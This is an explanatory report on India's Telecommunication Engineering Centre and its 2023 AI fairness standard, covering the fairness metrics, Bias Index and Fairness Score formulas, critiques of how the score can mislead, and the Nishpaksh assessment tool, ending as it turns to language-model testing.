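# India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre and its AI fairness and trust standards

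## TEC and its move into AI fairness, up to 2022

The Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC) is the technical arm of India's Department of Telecommunications. It writes specifications for telecom equipment and certifies products against them. In 2023 it also published a voluntary standard for measuring whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system, in any sector, treats groups of people equally. The standard is TEC 57050:2023, "Fairness Assessment and Rating of Artificial Intelligence Systems" (the fairness standard). Two events in early 2022 helped lead to it. A TEC official and two co-authors proposed a way to certify AI systems as fair, and a few weeks later TEC asked the public how such an assessment should work.

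### What TEC is and what it can compel

Sources disagree on when TEC was founded. Startup India's *Telecommunication Engineering Centre (TEC)*, a page on a government portal, gives 1986, while the consultancy Corpbiz gives 1991. G&M Compliance's *India Telecom TEC Certification Service* dates TEC's voluntary certification from 1991, which may be where the later year comes from.

In an induction note on its structure, the Department of Telecommunications lists TEC as a technical body and an "attached office", meaning an executive arm of the department. Unlike the sector's regulator and appeals tribunal, TEC is not a statutory body, but it is India's recognised standards-setting organisation for telecom and related information technology, as OpenGov Asia notes.

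According to the foreword to its *Testing & Certification Procedure* (2024), the Telecommunication Engineering Centre issues standards and several kinds of requirement documents for telecom products and services, evaluates equipment in the field, designates test laboratories and contributes to the work of international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union. Regional centres in New Delhi, Bengaluru, Mumbai and Kolkata carry out testing.

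Only part of this work has the force of law. Since 1 October 2018, a 2017 amendment to the Indian Telegraph Rules has required sellers to have certain telecom equipment tested and certified before it goes on the market. The government designates the products covered, and TEC writes the "Essential Requirements" for them. The rules are meant to prevent equipment from degrading the network, endangering users, weakening security or exceeding limits on radio emissions. An operator's licence can require further tests. For other products, TEC certification is voluntary.

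The 2017 rules give TEC no authority over a bank's credit model or a hospital's triage software, because these are not telecom equipment. TEC described its AI work as "Voluntary Fairness Assessment" from its first announcement, and it could hardly have made the assessment mandatory under those rules.

### Why a telecom body took up AI in every sector

TEC gave its reasons for assessing AI fairness in a February 2022 statement, preserved in Communications Today's *TEC initiates fairness assessment of AI/ML systems*. Organisations were using AI in healthcare, farming, finance, defence and policing-related fields such as surveillance, and government offices were using it to deliver public services. A biased system would favour one population over another. TEC argued that checking AI systems for fairness would become a legal requirement once courts and public offices relied on them. Certification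 would also help start-ups and small firms, because buyers would trust a product more if "a neutral government agency such as TEC" had certified it.

TEC cited the National Digital Communications Policy of 2018, which calls for the deployment and adoption of AI, as its authority. This mandate is rather thin, since the telecom department's summary of the policy lists AI with 5G, cloud computing and big data as a technology for the country to harness, and does not make TEC responsible for the fairness of AI in hospitals or courts. The department had earlier published a discussion paper on an "Indian AI stack", and Kakkar and Singh responded to it for a law university in Delhi in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*. TEC had a stronger practical case, because it already knew how to write test procedures and issue certificates, and no other Indian agency was yet certifying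 AI systems for fairness.

India had principles for responsible AI, but no government body had adopted an official definition of fairness. NITI Aayog, the central government's policy think tank, had published its *Responsible AI* approach document in 2021, with a self-assessment guide for companies. TEC later drew on three of its principles for the fairness standard: equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination. None of these specifies what an engineer should compute. The Bureau of Indian Standards (2022), the national standards body, was circulating its own document on detecting and treating bias in AI systems, with comments due by 20 April 2022.

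### Five ways to measure a gap between groups

The first engineering proposal in TEC's move into AI fairness was *Fairness Score and Process Standardization*, a paper by Agarwal, Agarwal and Agarwal dated 19 January 2022. Avinash Agarwal worked at TEC, and his co-authors were at the software company Adobe and the Manipal Institute of Technology. They presented it as a research proposal, not as TEC policy.

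Agarwal and colleagues start with protected attributes, which are characteristics such as gender, race or caste on which a system's outcomes should not unfairly depend. For each attribute, an assessor names a privileged group, which is presumed to be favoured, and an unprivileged group. The paper assesses group fairness by comparing rates of outcomes between the two groups. Individual fairness instead requires that two people who differ only in a protected attribute get similar results. They concede that group averages may misrepresent what happens to individuals, but leave individual fairness to later extensions of the method.

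In the formulas, $S=1$ is the privileged group and $S=0$ is the unprivileged group. $Y$ is the label in the data and $Y'$ is the system's prediction, and a value of 1 for either means the favourable outcome. The first two metrics compare how often each group receives that outcome, one as a difference and the other as a ratio.

Statistical parity difference:

$$SPD = P(Y=1 \mid S=0) - P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$$

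Disparate impact:

$$DI = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid S=0)}{P(Y=1 \mid S=1)}$$

The ideal value is 0 for the difference and 1 for the ratio. The paper applies both to training data, which is why it uses $Y$, but the same arithmetic works on a finished system's decisions. If a lender's system approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the statistical parity difference is 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 and the disparate impact is 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines of 1978, which the paper cites, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. If the lender approved only 4 men and 3 women of the same 100 each, the ratio would still be 0.75, but the difference would shrink to −0.01.

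Neither metric accounts for real, relevant differences between the groups. The paper's example is breast cancer, where equal rates for men and women would be absurd. The other three metrics therefore compare the system's predictions with what was true.

Equal opportunity difference is the gap in true positive rates, that is, in how often people who merit the favourable outcome get it:

$$EOD = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=1) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=1)$$

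Equal mis-opportunity difference is the gap in false positive rates, or how often people who do not merit the outcome get it anyway:

$$EMOD = P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=0) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=0)$$

Average odds difference combines the two:

$$AOD = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left[ P(Y'=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) - P(Y'=1 \mid S=1, Y=y) \right]$$

(Agarwal and colleagues print this last formula without the summation sign, but their reported values match the sum.) All three have an ideal value of 0.

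Suppose that 60 of the 100 men and 50 of the 100 women would repay a loan. The system approves 54 of the 60 men who would repay and 40 of the 50 women who would, so the rates are 0.90 and 0.80 and the equal opportunity difference is 0.10. It also approves 6 of the 40 men who would default and 5 of the 50 women who would, so those rates are 0.15 and 0.10 and the equal mis-opportunity difference is 0.05. The average odds difference is −0.075. Approvals still total 60 and 45, but only part of the gap now reflects a difference in repayment.

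The metrics use different sign conventions, so a results table is easy to misread. Statistical parity difference subtracts the privileged group's rate from the unprivileged group's, while the two opportunity metrics do the reverse, so a disadvantage to women is negative in the first and positive in the other two. Average odds difference returns to the first convention. It equals minus half the sum of the two opportunity metrics, so it adds no information to them, and it can hide a problem because gaps of 0.10 in one and −0.10 in the other average to 0.

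These three metrics are also harder to use in practice because they need cases where the right answer is known. For equal opportunity, the paper lists the need for a large amount of labelled historical data as a drawback.

### The proposal for a fairness certificate

Many organisations that buy AI systems lack the means to test them, and Agarwal and colleagues saw no reason to rely on the developer's claims. They based their scheme on website security audits, in which designated agencies check a site against an accepted list of weaknesses. A neutral agency would check AI systems for fairness in the same way and issue a certificate. The scheme did not cover advice on how to repair a system that failed.

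The procedure has twelve steps, though the last two are conditions on the other ten. The assessor first identifies the protected attributes, then the privileged and unprivileged group for each, and then sets a tolerance band, the range around a metric's ideal value within which the system counts as fair. The assessor next checks the training data using statistical parity difference and disparate impact. Once the system is trained, the assessor runs it on separate test data and computes the other three metrics on its predictions. A plot shows which values lie inside the band. The assessor then condenses the metrics into a Bias Index for each attribute and one Fairness Score for the system, which can form the basis for a certificate.

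Under step eleven, if a developer refuses to hand over its training data, the assessor skips the check on that data and assesses only the system's outputs, using test data as close to unbiased as possible. The certificate must state that the check was omitted. The paper also suggested that the law could oblige developers to share training data for some uses.

The twelfth step recommends periodic recertification, because a system that keeps learning from real cases can pick up new biases after its first test. This differs from TEC's usual work of certifying telecom equipment, where each model is a fixed product and its maker needs only one certificate for it. At that time, the certificate was valid for five years and covered every unit sold.

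### The consultation of early 2022

TEC opened its consultation with a letter dated 22 February 2022, and the Department of Telecommunications published *Telecommunication Engineering Centre TEC initiates fairness assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 25 February. The public had until 8 March to respond, according to Business Standard's *TEC seeks inputs for norms to address social, legal issues in AI* (2022), and the tracker Digital Policy Alert also records the consultation as closed on that date. Yet the submissions from BSA (2022), the global software industry's lobby, and NASSCOM (2022), India's technology trade association, are both dated 25 March, seventeen days after the announced deadline. This suggests that TEC had extended the deadline, although neither association mentions an extension.

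TEC asked how to classify AI systems for assessment, what kinds of bias to look for, which metrics companies used, and how an assessor should handle code and training data. NASSCOM answered these questions but argued that fairness is a normative concept with no universally accepted definition. It said some definitions rest on equality, which gives everyone the same, and others on equity, which gives people what they need to succeed. A standard based on equality, it argued, cannot accommodate cases that call for equity. NASSCOM concluded that the concept was not clear enough to prescribe a standard, "even if it is meant to be adopted voluntarily".

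Citing *Reimagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, NASSCOM also argued that perceptions of fairness vary across cultures, so India had to work out what fairness meant in its own context before it assessed any system. The January paper was open to this criticism because Agarwal and colleagues had tested their method on gender, race and marital status, with "white" as the privileged race, but not on caste or religion.

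BSA was more supportive of the project but more worried about its form. In its submission, which BSA (2023) later attached to a second letter, it welcomed a voluntary framework but wanted it confined to high-risk systems. It preferred impact assessments to technical requirements. In an impact assessment, a company documents a system's risks and what it does about them. BSA also asked TEC to coordinate with NITI Aayog and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, and to follow the international standards then being drafted. It noted, as TEC's own consultation document had, that it is generally impossible to satisfy all fairness metrics at once. It said TEC should therefore explain how to choose among the metrics and endorse none of them.

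A third association, IAMAI, objected to making outside audits the default in its *Submission on Framework for Fairness Assessment of Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning Systems*, arguing that they would expose its members' confidential datasets. Step eleven of the January procedure already partly addressed this concern by allowing an audit without the training data.

TEC also had an answer to the charge of rigidity, since a standard can fix the procedure and let the assessor choose metrics and thresholds for each use. Agarwal and colleagues had already included this flexibility in their steps, which name particular metrics "or any other metric considered appropriate". They would also narrow the tolerance band where bias is intolerable and widen it where bias matters little. These provisions meet most of BSA's objection on metrics.

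This freedom of choice does less to address NASSCOM's point that India had not yet decided what fairness means. All five metrics treat equal rates as the ideal, so a scheme that deliberately approves a disadvantaged caste more often than others, to make up for past exclusion, counts as a deviation from fairness. An assessor could pick another metric, but would then be deciding what fairness means. Freedom of choice also makes systems harder to compare, though comparison is one of the paper's main aims, and the paper advises elsewhere in its procedure that the band should ideally stay fixed. The paper also warns that whoever selects the privileged and unprivileged groups can do so in a way that produces a favourable result. It leaves that problem, and the question of who should decide which attributes to protect, to later research.

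## The 2023 fairness standard and how its score is calculated

TEC issued a draft of the fairness standard on 29 December 2022, about nine months after the first round of comments, and invited a second round. NASSCOM (2023), which had said in 2022 that fairness was too unclear a concept to standardise, described the draft as "a good approach". NASSCOM still doubted that one standard could serve every sector, because what counts as biased depends on the use. It wanted TEC, the sector regulators and companies to test the draft together in each domain.

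Several of NASSCOM's nine recommendations follow from that doubt. It asked for worked use cases from a few sectors, a telecom trial with the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI), and supervised trials (sandboxes) with the securities regulator and the central bank. It also suggested that TEC try the draft on government AI, such as Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to admit air passengers, and the "faceless" system for assessing income tax. It proposed a label based on a system's fairness score for end users who know little about the product. NASSCOM also wanted TEC to delete the notes in the draft's risk checklist because they might prejudice an auditor.

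The draft was voluntary, but BSA objected that it envisaged regulators in some sectors requiring certificates from outside auditors. BSA preferred self-assessment, arguing that there were no agreed criteria for auditing AI bias and no professional body that trained or governed AI auditors, so audit quality would probably depend on price. These points were reasonable in January 2023, but self-assessment gives up the main benefit of the 2022 proposal, that a buyer would not have to rely on the developer's word.

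TEC released the final standard on 7 July 2023, according to OpenGov Asia. Agarwal, Kumar and Nene (2025) summarise its contents in *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*. Two of the three worked at TEC, and Avinash Agarwal had also co-written the 2022 proposal. Their summary does not record which comments TEC accepted, but it hints at one change. BSA had complained that the draft mentioned the "AI lifecycle" without naming its stages, and the 2025 summary names them. The summary does not mention a label, a trial with TRAI or a test on Digi Yatra, but it is short and could easily have left these out.

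### What the standard covers

The standard is mainly for tabular data and supervised learning. Tabular data comes in rows and columns, like a file of loan applications, and a supervised system learns from past cases with known answers. Credit models and tools that shortlist job applicants fit this description, but chatbots do not. The 2025 paper proposes extending the standard to images, text and language models.

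Agarwal and colleagues list six dimensions of an assessment, one of which is the type of bias. Pre-existing bias comes from social inequities in the training data, technical bias from the design or training of the model, and emergent bias from using the system in a new setting. For example, a lender's model would show emergent bias if it treated two groups equally in the city where the lender built it but unequally in a rural district.

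Two more dimensions are the kind of data and the kind of model. The kind of model includes whether the assessor can inspect all of it (an open box), part of it (a grey box) or only its inputs and outputs (a closed box). The assessor also considers which component to test, such as the data, the model or the user interface, and at which stage of the lifecycle, from data collection to deployment. The sixth dimension is the level of risk. The scheme includes video, audio and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), although the standard's tests concentrate on tabular data and supervised models.

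### The three steps of an assessment

An assessment begins with a questionnaire about possible sources of bias in the data, the model and the conditions of use. The answers place the system at high, medium or low risk. This rating helps determine what test data the assessor needs, how varied it must be and how much bias is acceptable. The draft's criteria for high risk, as BSA quotes them, included substantial harm to people's safety and a significant effect on their eligibility for benefits. Another criterion was that the system aims to correct existing social biases, so a system meant to favour an excluded caste would apparently get closer scrutiny.

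In the second step, the assessor chooses fairness metrics for the system's use and sets a threshold for each. The options include statistical parity difference and equal opportunity difference. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026), a paper on a software tool that applies the standard, gives healthcare and recruitment as examples of sectors that may need different metrics and thresholds.

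In the third step, testing, the assessor runs the system under various scenarios, compares outcomes across protected attributes such as race, gender and age, and combines the results into the Bias Index and the Fairness Score. Testing takes place before and after deployment.

Either the developer or an independent auditor can carry out these steps. Prakash and colleagues say that their tool's reports follow TEC's certification template and suit both self-assessment and outside audits. The reports give the system's risk category, its scores and the full questionnaire responses. Neither paper names an agency authorized to issue certificates under the standard. A "rating" could therefore come from the developer or an outside auditor, and a buyer needs to know who produced it.

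### The two formulas

The 2022 paper by Agarwal and colleagues introduced both measures, and the standard adopted them. For protected attribute $i$, the Bias Index is

$$BI_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(M_{ij}-M'_j\right)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of fairness metrics, $M_{ij}$ is the value of metric $j$ for that attribute, and $M'_j$ is the metric's ideal value, which is 0 for a difference and 1 for a ratio. The Fairness Score combines the indexes of all $m$ attributes:

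$$FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} BI_i^2}$$

Both formulas square each number, average the squares and take the square root of that average (a root mean square). Squaring removes the minus signs, so a gap in favour of women cannot cancel one in favour of men. It also gives large deviations more weight than a plain average would. A system with no measured bias has indexes of 0 and a score of 1.

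The paper's main test used the UCI Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 American census. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Agarwal and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on 85% of the records and tested it on the rest. They named men, white people and married people as the privileged groups.

For gender, the five metrics contribute to the Bias Index as follows:

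| Metric | Value | Ideal | Squared deviation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | −0.1945 | 0 | 0.0378 | 7.8% |
| Disparate impact | 0.3598 | 1 | 0.4099 | 84.5% |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.1257 | 0 | 0.0158 | 3.3% |
| Equal mis-opportunity difference | 0.0958 | 0 | 0.0092 | 1.9% |
| Average odds difference | −0.1108 | 0 | 0.0123 | 2.5% |

The squares add up to 0.4849. Dividing by five gives 0.0970, and the square root is 0.3114, the published index for gender. The index is 0.1864 for race and 0.4948 for marital status, so the score is

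$$FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{0.1864^2+0.3114^2+0.4948^2}{3}} = 0.6457$$

### Why one metric dominates the score

Disparate impact accounts for about 85% of the squared total for gender. It is the only ratio among the five metrics, and a ratio can be far from its ideal even when the difference between two rates is small. In the Adult training data, about 30% of men and 11% of women are in the high-income group. The difference between these rates is 0.19, but their ratio is 0.64 away from 1. Averaging ratios and differences on the same scale gives the ratio most of the weight, and this effect can be stronger when the favourable outcome is rarer.

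The ratio can also fall at most 1 below its ideal, but it has no upper limit. If an assessor named women as the privileged group in the Adult data, the four differences would only change sign, but disparate impact would become 2.78 and the Bias Index for gender would rise from 0.31 to 0.81, even though the data and model were the same. For marital status, the same swap would push the index above 1, which would make the Fairness Score negative if that attribute were assessed alone.

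Average odds difference distorts the index less. It only combines the two opportunity metrics, so the index counts their gaps twice when both favour the same group. When they favour opposite groups, the average can be near zero, which lowers the index.

### Testing the pass mark

Agarwal and colleagues thought a perfectly unbiased system impossible, so they allowed a tolerance band of ±10% around each ideal value. From this they inferred that a Bias Index up to 0.1 means no bias on an attribute, and that a Fairness Score of at least 0.9 means a fair system. If every metric is within 0.1 of its ideal, the index cannot exceed 0.1, but an index below 0.1 does not guarantee that every metric is within 0.1 of its ideal. With five metrics, for example, one can be off by 0.22 and the index will still be below 0.1 if the other four are perfect.

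They trained seven models, four of them on data resampled to balance favourable outcomes between the two groups on one attribute. The other two datasets cover credit risk in Germany and an insurer's customers.

| Training data | Index, race | Index, gender | Index, marital status | Fairness Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, original | 0.1864 | 0.3114 | 0.4948 | 0.6457 |
| UCI Adult, gender balanced | 0.2005 | 0.0449 | 0.4725 | 0.7025 |
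| UCI Adult, race balanced | 0.0487 | 0.3038 | 0.5208 | 0.6508 |
| UCI Adult, marital status balanced | 0.1646 | 0.0687 | 0.0627 | 0.8909 |
| German Credit, original | – | 0.1037 | – | 0.8963 |
| German Credit, sex balanced | – | 0.0864 | – | 0.9136 |
| Health insurance, original | – | 0.1122 | – | 0.8878 |

The score moves in a sensible direction on the Adult data, where balancing any attribute sharply lowers its index. Agarwal and colleagues also say that balancing one attribute tends to reduce bias in the others. That holds for marital status, but balancing gender raised the index for race, and balancing race raised the index for marital status.

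Only the sex-balanced German Credit model passes, and its pass is doubtful. Its equal mis-opportunity difference is 0.1670, well outside the band. The model wrongly rated men with bad credit as good risks more often than it did women with bad credit. This gap was 0.1333 before balancing. The equal opportunity difference also grew in size, from 0.0679 to 0.0890, and changed direction, so creditworthy women now did better than creditworthy men.

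The score rose anyway, for two reasons. Balancing the training data makes two of the five metrics, statistical parity difference and disparate impact, perfect by construction. The two opportunity gaps also now had opposite signs, so average odds difference shrank from 0.1006 to 0.0390. With only the three metrics that describe the model's predictions, the score would have fallen from 0.896 to 0.888. The paper nevertheless treats the gender bias as resolved. It gives no margins of error, so readers cannot tell whether a change of this size is more than chance. Prakash and colleagues later included 95% confidence intervals in their version of the testing step.

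The health insurance model has the opposite problem. It predicts which customers would buy vehicle insurance, and all its metrics except disparate impact are within 0.035 of their ideals. Its disparate impact of 0.7519 reflects a gap of about three percentage points in the training data, where roughly 14% of men and 10% of women were interested. That ratio accounts for 98% of the squared total and lowers the score from 0.981 to 0.8878, which is a fail. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this dataset shows no significant gender bias, and also that the score judged all seven cases correctly. These conclusions contradict each other if 0.9 is the pass mark.

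A developer could exploit this sensitivity by withholding its training data, since the assessor would then skip the first two metrics. On the published figures, the health insurance model would score 0.991 instead of 0.888, and the original Adult model 0.794 instead of 0.646, though the nearly unbiased test data required in such cases could change these numbers somewhat. The paper claims that the Fairness Score can compare systems even when assessors use different metrics, but its own data do not support that, and two scores are comparable only if they are calculated from the same metrics.

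### How a biased attribute can disappear

Averaging across attributes creates another weakness. Suppose that an assessor examines ten attributes, of which nine have a Bias Index of 0 and the tenth has an index of 0.3, about as high as gender in the original Adult data. The score is

$$FS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{0.3^2}{10}} = 0.905$$

The system passes, but it would have scored 0.70 if the assessor had examined only the biased attribute. In general, one biased attribute among $m$ lowers the score by its index divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so a developer can improve a score by adding attributes on which the system does well. A plain average would hide the bias even more, giving a score of 0.97.

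However, the score is only one part of the procedure. The assessor also checks every metric against the tolerance band and reports a separate Bias Index for each attribute, so the 0.3 would be visible, as would the 0.1670 in the German Credit model. Agarwal and colleagues intended the indexes to show which attributes were biased and the score to describe the system overall.

The reply works for anyone who reads the full results. It is weaker for a certificate, because the 2022 procedure states only that certification can follow from "the above observations", not whether one metric outside the band rules it out. The reply would fail for the kind of consumer label NASSCOM proposed if the label showed only the score. Showing the worst Bias Index beside the score could avoid much of the problem.

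The separate checks also depend on the choice of attributes and groups, and Agarwal and colleagues worried that someone could manipulate that choice. They added that the same person might be in the privileged group in one use and the unprivileged group in another, which makes a strict rule hard to write.

Merging groups can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from a privileged caste, 40% from a second caste and 76% from a third, and that the second and third are equally large. If the assessor treats those two as one unprivileged group, its approval rate is 58% and the disparate impact is 0.97, well within the band. For the second caste alone, it is 0.67. The 2022 experiment merged groups this way by putting everyone "other than White" into one category. In their 2025 paper, Agarwal and colleagues themselves warn that a label such as "non-white" in image data can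 obscure diversity within a group.

A system can also be biased against people with a particular combination of attributes. Suppose it approves 60% each of upper-caste men and lower-caste women, but only 40% each of upper-caste women and lower-caste men. If the four groups are equally large, the approval rate is 50% for men, for women and for each caste, so both selection-rate metrics give perfect scores for gender and caste. The 2022 paper recommends checking attributes one at a time because testing them together is difficult, but that method cannot detect this pattern.

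### Whether 0.9 is still the pass mark

The 2022 paper already argued that inflexible thresholds are impractical because the meaning of the numbers is often subjective. Neither of the later papers mentions 0.9 when describing the standard. Agarwal and colleagues (2025) write that a score near 1 indicates minimal bias, and in both papers the assessor sets thresholds for the particular system. TEC may therefore have dropped the universal pass mark, though neither paper says so outright.

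Context-dependent thresholds suit a standard meant for both hospitals and recruiters, but they make the score harder to interpret on its own. A score of 0.88 might be acceptable for an advertising model but unacceptable for one that allocates hospital beds. A buyer comparing two certificates would need the thresholds, metrics and group definitions as well as the scores.

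## Tools and tests developed with universities since 2024

TEC now had a standard but no software for applying it, and it looked to universities to build some. It first signed an agreement with the Indraprastha Institute of Information Technology, Delhi (IIIT Delhi), then another with Amrita Vishwa Vidyapeetham on 14 February 2024. According to OpenGov Asia, both agreements aimed to produce tools for assessing the risk of bias and a framework for certifying AI systems as fair and reliable. Avinash Agarwal, co-author of the 2022 proposal, signed the Amrita agreement for TEC. TEC signed a second agreement with IIIT Delhi on 19 November 2025. According to News On AIR's *TEC and IIIT-Delhi Sign MoU on Telecom Research* (2025), it covers telecom research more broadly, including AI in telecom, 5G and 6G, and test frameworks.

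Funding for this kind of work came from outside the telecom department, through the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY). The government approved the mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees). One of its seven parts, "Safe & Trusted AI", supports Indian tools and guidelines for responsible AI. The mission invited proposals in 2024, received more than 2,000 and chose eight that October, according to News On AIR's *IndiaAI Mission Selects Eight Responsible AI Projects* (2024).

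A table from the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) lists TEC as a partner in three of the eight projects. TEC and IIIT Delhi are building tools to certify fairness, and TEC and Amrita are building a framework for testing applications of large language models. The third project, on privacy, has three university partners. TEC's role in these projects partly meets BSA's 2022 request that it coordinate with MeitY. In the projects without TEC, IIT Roorkee and the National Institute of Technology in Raipur are working on ways to reduce bias, which TEC's certification scheme leaves to developers. Civic Data Labs is building a toolkit that would involve citizens in auditing algorithms. By July 2026 the programme had grown to 13 projects.

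### Nishpaksh, a tool for applying the fairness standard

The fairness project has produced Nishpaksh (Hindi for "impartial"), a web-based tool that guides an assessor through the standard's three steps. It seems to have grown out of student work. *Fairness and bias in AI/ML systems* (Raj and Gaur, 2024) described a tool that takes a trained model and a dataset and returns a fairness score. Ranjitha Prasad, who advised Raj and Gaur at IIIT Delhi, later co-wrote the Nishpaksh paper with Shashank Prakash and Avinash Agarwal.

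Prakash and colleagues compare Nishpaksh with existing free toolkits such as IBM's AI Fairness 360, which has more than seventy bias metrics and nine methods for reducing bias. Nishpaksh is meant to follow TEC's procedure and produce the paperwork for a certificate, which the other toolkits were not designed to do. It does not compete with them on the number of metrics.

An audit starts with a survey of seven areas, each rated from 1 (very low risk) to 5 (very high):

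- The data area includes inherited historical bias, missing groups and inconsistent labelling.
- The model area includes the choice of features and whether performance is consistent across groups.
- Under pipeline and infrastructure, the assessor looks for data leakage, which occurs when information from the test data gets into training, and for efficiency measures that harm fairness.
- Interface and integration concerns barriers that make a system harder for some groups to use.
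- Deployment concerns differences between the training data and the cases the system meets in use.
- The human-in-the-loop questions ask whether the people overseeing the system reduce its bias or add to it.
- The system-level questions follow a user's whole journey and compare error rates from end to end.

The tool marks each question as procedural or technical and combines the answers into a weighted risk score. Prakash and colleagues do not publish the weights, and their scale is not entirely consistent. The survey's levels run from "very low" to "very high", while the criteria for assigning levels run from "very low" to "high" and include "medium-high". The standard has three levels.

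The criteria also mix how carefully a team worked with how its model behaves. "Medium" describes a team that used standard methods without considering bias, while "High" describes models that are easy to manipulate and have very different error rates across groups. An assessor would normally learn those error rates in the third step, so a developer that has never measured them could get a lower initial risk rating than one that has.

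In the second step, the user enters the model type and task, answers questions about the model's purpose, and selects metrics and thresholds suited to the sector. A hospital and a recruiter can therefore set different limits, as the standard intends, but the paper does not recommend thresholds for any sector.

The third step runs the model on data that includes the correct answers and each person's protected attributes. Nishpaksh calculates performance measures, such as accuracy, alongside the fairness metrics. The fairness metrics include the Theil index, an inequality measure from economics that can show how unevenly a model spreads benefits among individuals.

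It then uses the bootstrap to estimate how much each result could vary by chance. The software usually draws many random samples from the test data, putting each record back after drawing it, and recalculates the metric on every sample. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. This improves on the 2022 method. In the earlier example, a lender approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. Its statistical parity difference of −0.15 is outside a tolerance band of ±0.1, but the interval runs from about −0.29 to −0.01, so the lender might well be inside the band. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women and the same approval rates, the interval shrinks to about −0.19 to −0.11, and the lender clearly fails. Prakash and colleagues do not explain how an assessor should treat an interval that crosses the threshold.

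The final report includes charts of the gaps between groups. An assessor can save an unfinished audit and resume it later.

### The COMPAS test

Prakash and colleagues tested Nishpaksh on COMPAS, a US dataset of criminal defendants often used to study algorithmic bias. It records each person's age, race, sex, number of prior offences and whether they reoffended within two years. The team trained three logistic regression models, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The "fair" baseline was trained under constraints meant to equalise the rate of favourable predictions between groups. The "racial bias" and "gender bias" models used race-related and gender-related features without these constraints.

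The published results are as follows, with 0 as the ideal for every metric:

| Metric | Baseline ("fair") | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | 0.187 | 0.106 | −0.287 |
| Normalized disparate impact | 0.753 | 0.368 | −0.699 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 0.226 | 0.094 | −0.368 |
| Average odds difference | 0.176 | 0.074 | −0.273 |
| Equalized odds | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.273 |

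Normalized disparate impact is the disparate impact ratio minus 1. Equalized odds is the absolute gap in true positive rates plus the absolute gap in false positive rates.

In the table by Prakash and colleagues, the baseline is further from parity for race than the racial bias model on every metric, yet they describe the baseline as close to parity and the other two models as noticeably worse. The first two rows imply that the baseline gave the favourable prediction to about 44% of the privileged group and 25% of the unprivileged group, although the constraints were supposed to equalise those rates.

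The paper does not state whether the baseline column compares racial groups or men and women. If it compares racial groups, either the constraints failed or somebody mislabelled the columns. If it compares men and women, the baseline is better than the gender bias model on every metric except normalized disparate impact, but then the table has no fair model to compare with the racial bias model.

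The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Prakash and colleagues describe a dataset in which 1 means that a person reoffended, but the formulas treat a prediction of 1 as the favourable outcome, and they do not mention reversing the labels. The −0.287 for gender could therefore mean that the model favoured women or that it predicted reoffending more often for women than for men.

The equalized odds row does not follow from the paper's formula, which adds the sizes of the two gaps. Average odds difference is half the sum of the same gaps with their signs kept, so equalized odds must be at least twice its size. The published equalized odds values are the average odds differences without their signs. The formula gives 0.352 for the baseline, 0.148 for the racial bias model and 0.546 for the gender bias model.

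A more serious problem concerns the Bias Index. In the 2022 definition, it measures how far a system's metrics are from their ideal values. Prakash and colleagues instead define it as the distance from the metrics of the baseline model. They do not report any Bias Indexes for the test, but the two definitions give these results when applied to the five published metrics:

| Bias Index, recalculated from the published metrics | Baseline ("fair") | Racial bias model | Gender bias model |
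|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from ideal values (2022 definition) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Distance from the baseline model | 0 | 0.20 | 0.76 |

The baseline scores 0 by construction, because any model's distance from itself is zero. The racial bias model gets a worse index than the baseline even though it is closer to parity throughout. A model with no measured bias would get 0.38. An assessor using this definition would also have to find a fair model for comparison, and a developer could get a good index by choosing a reference model with the same biases as its own model.

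Prakash and colleagues also depart from the 2022 method by dividing the privileged group's rate by the unprivileged group's, rather than the reverse. Using the 2022 paper's ratio would lower the baseline's index from 0.38 to 0.26 and raise the gender bias model's from 0.41 to 1.07. With gender as the only attribute, the gender bias model's Fairness Score would then be negative.

Neither the text nor the table gives a Fairness Score for any of the three models, though the abstract presents the test as evidence that Nishpaksh generates such scores. The table also has no confidence intervals, and Prakash and colleagues set no thresholds, so the test leaves out much of what is new in the tool. It shows that the software can compute metrics and draw charts, but not that it can tell a fair model from a biased one.

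These may be errors in the paper and not in the software, and readers can check the code. IIIT-Delhi links to a GitHub repository and to a listing on AI Kosh, the national platform for AI resources. Its page still refers users to the January 2026 paper for the tool's method.

Prakash and colleagues argue that India needs its own tool because caste, region and economic background can enter a model through proxies, features that indirectly reveal a protected attribute, as a surname or postcode might reveal caste. They say Nishpaksh can detect proxies but do not explain how. The COMPAS data do not include caste. Neither the paper nor the tool's page reports an audit of an Indian dataset or of a system in use. Like the standard, the tool handles only tabular data and supervised models. The team plans to add text and images, more types of model and advice on reducing bias.

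### TRACK-LLM and the testing of applications

The fairness standard suits systems that make yes-or-no decisions, because an assessor can count the decisions for each group. A large language model writes free text, and its answer may change with the wording of the question. TEC's project with Amrita addresses a broader question about language models than whether they treat groups equally.

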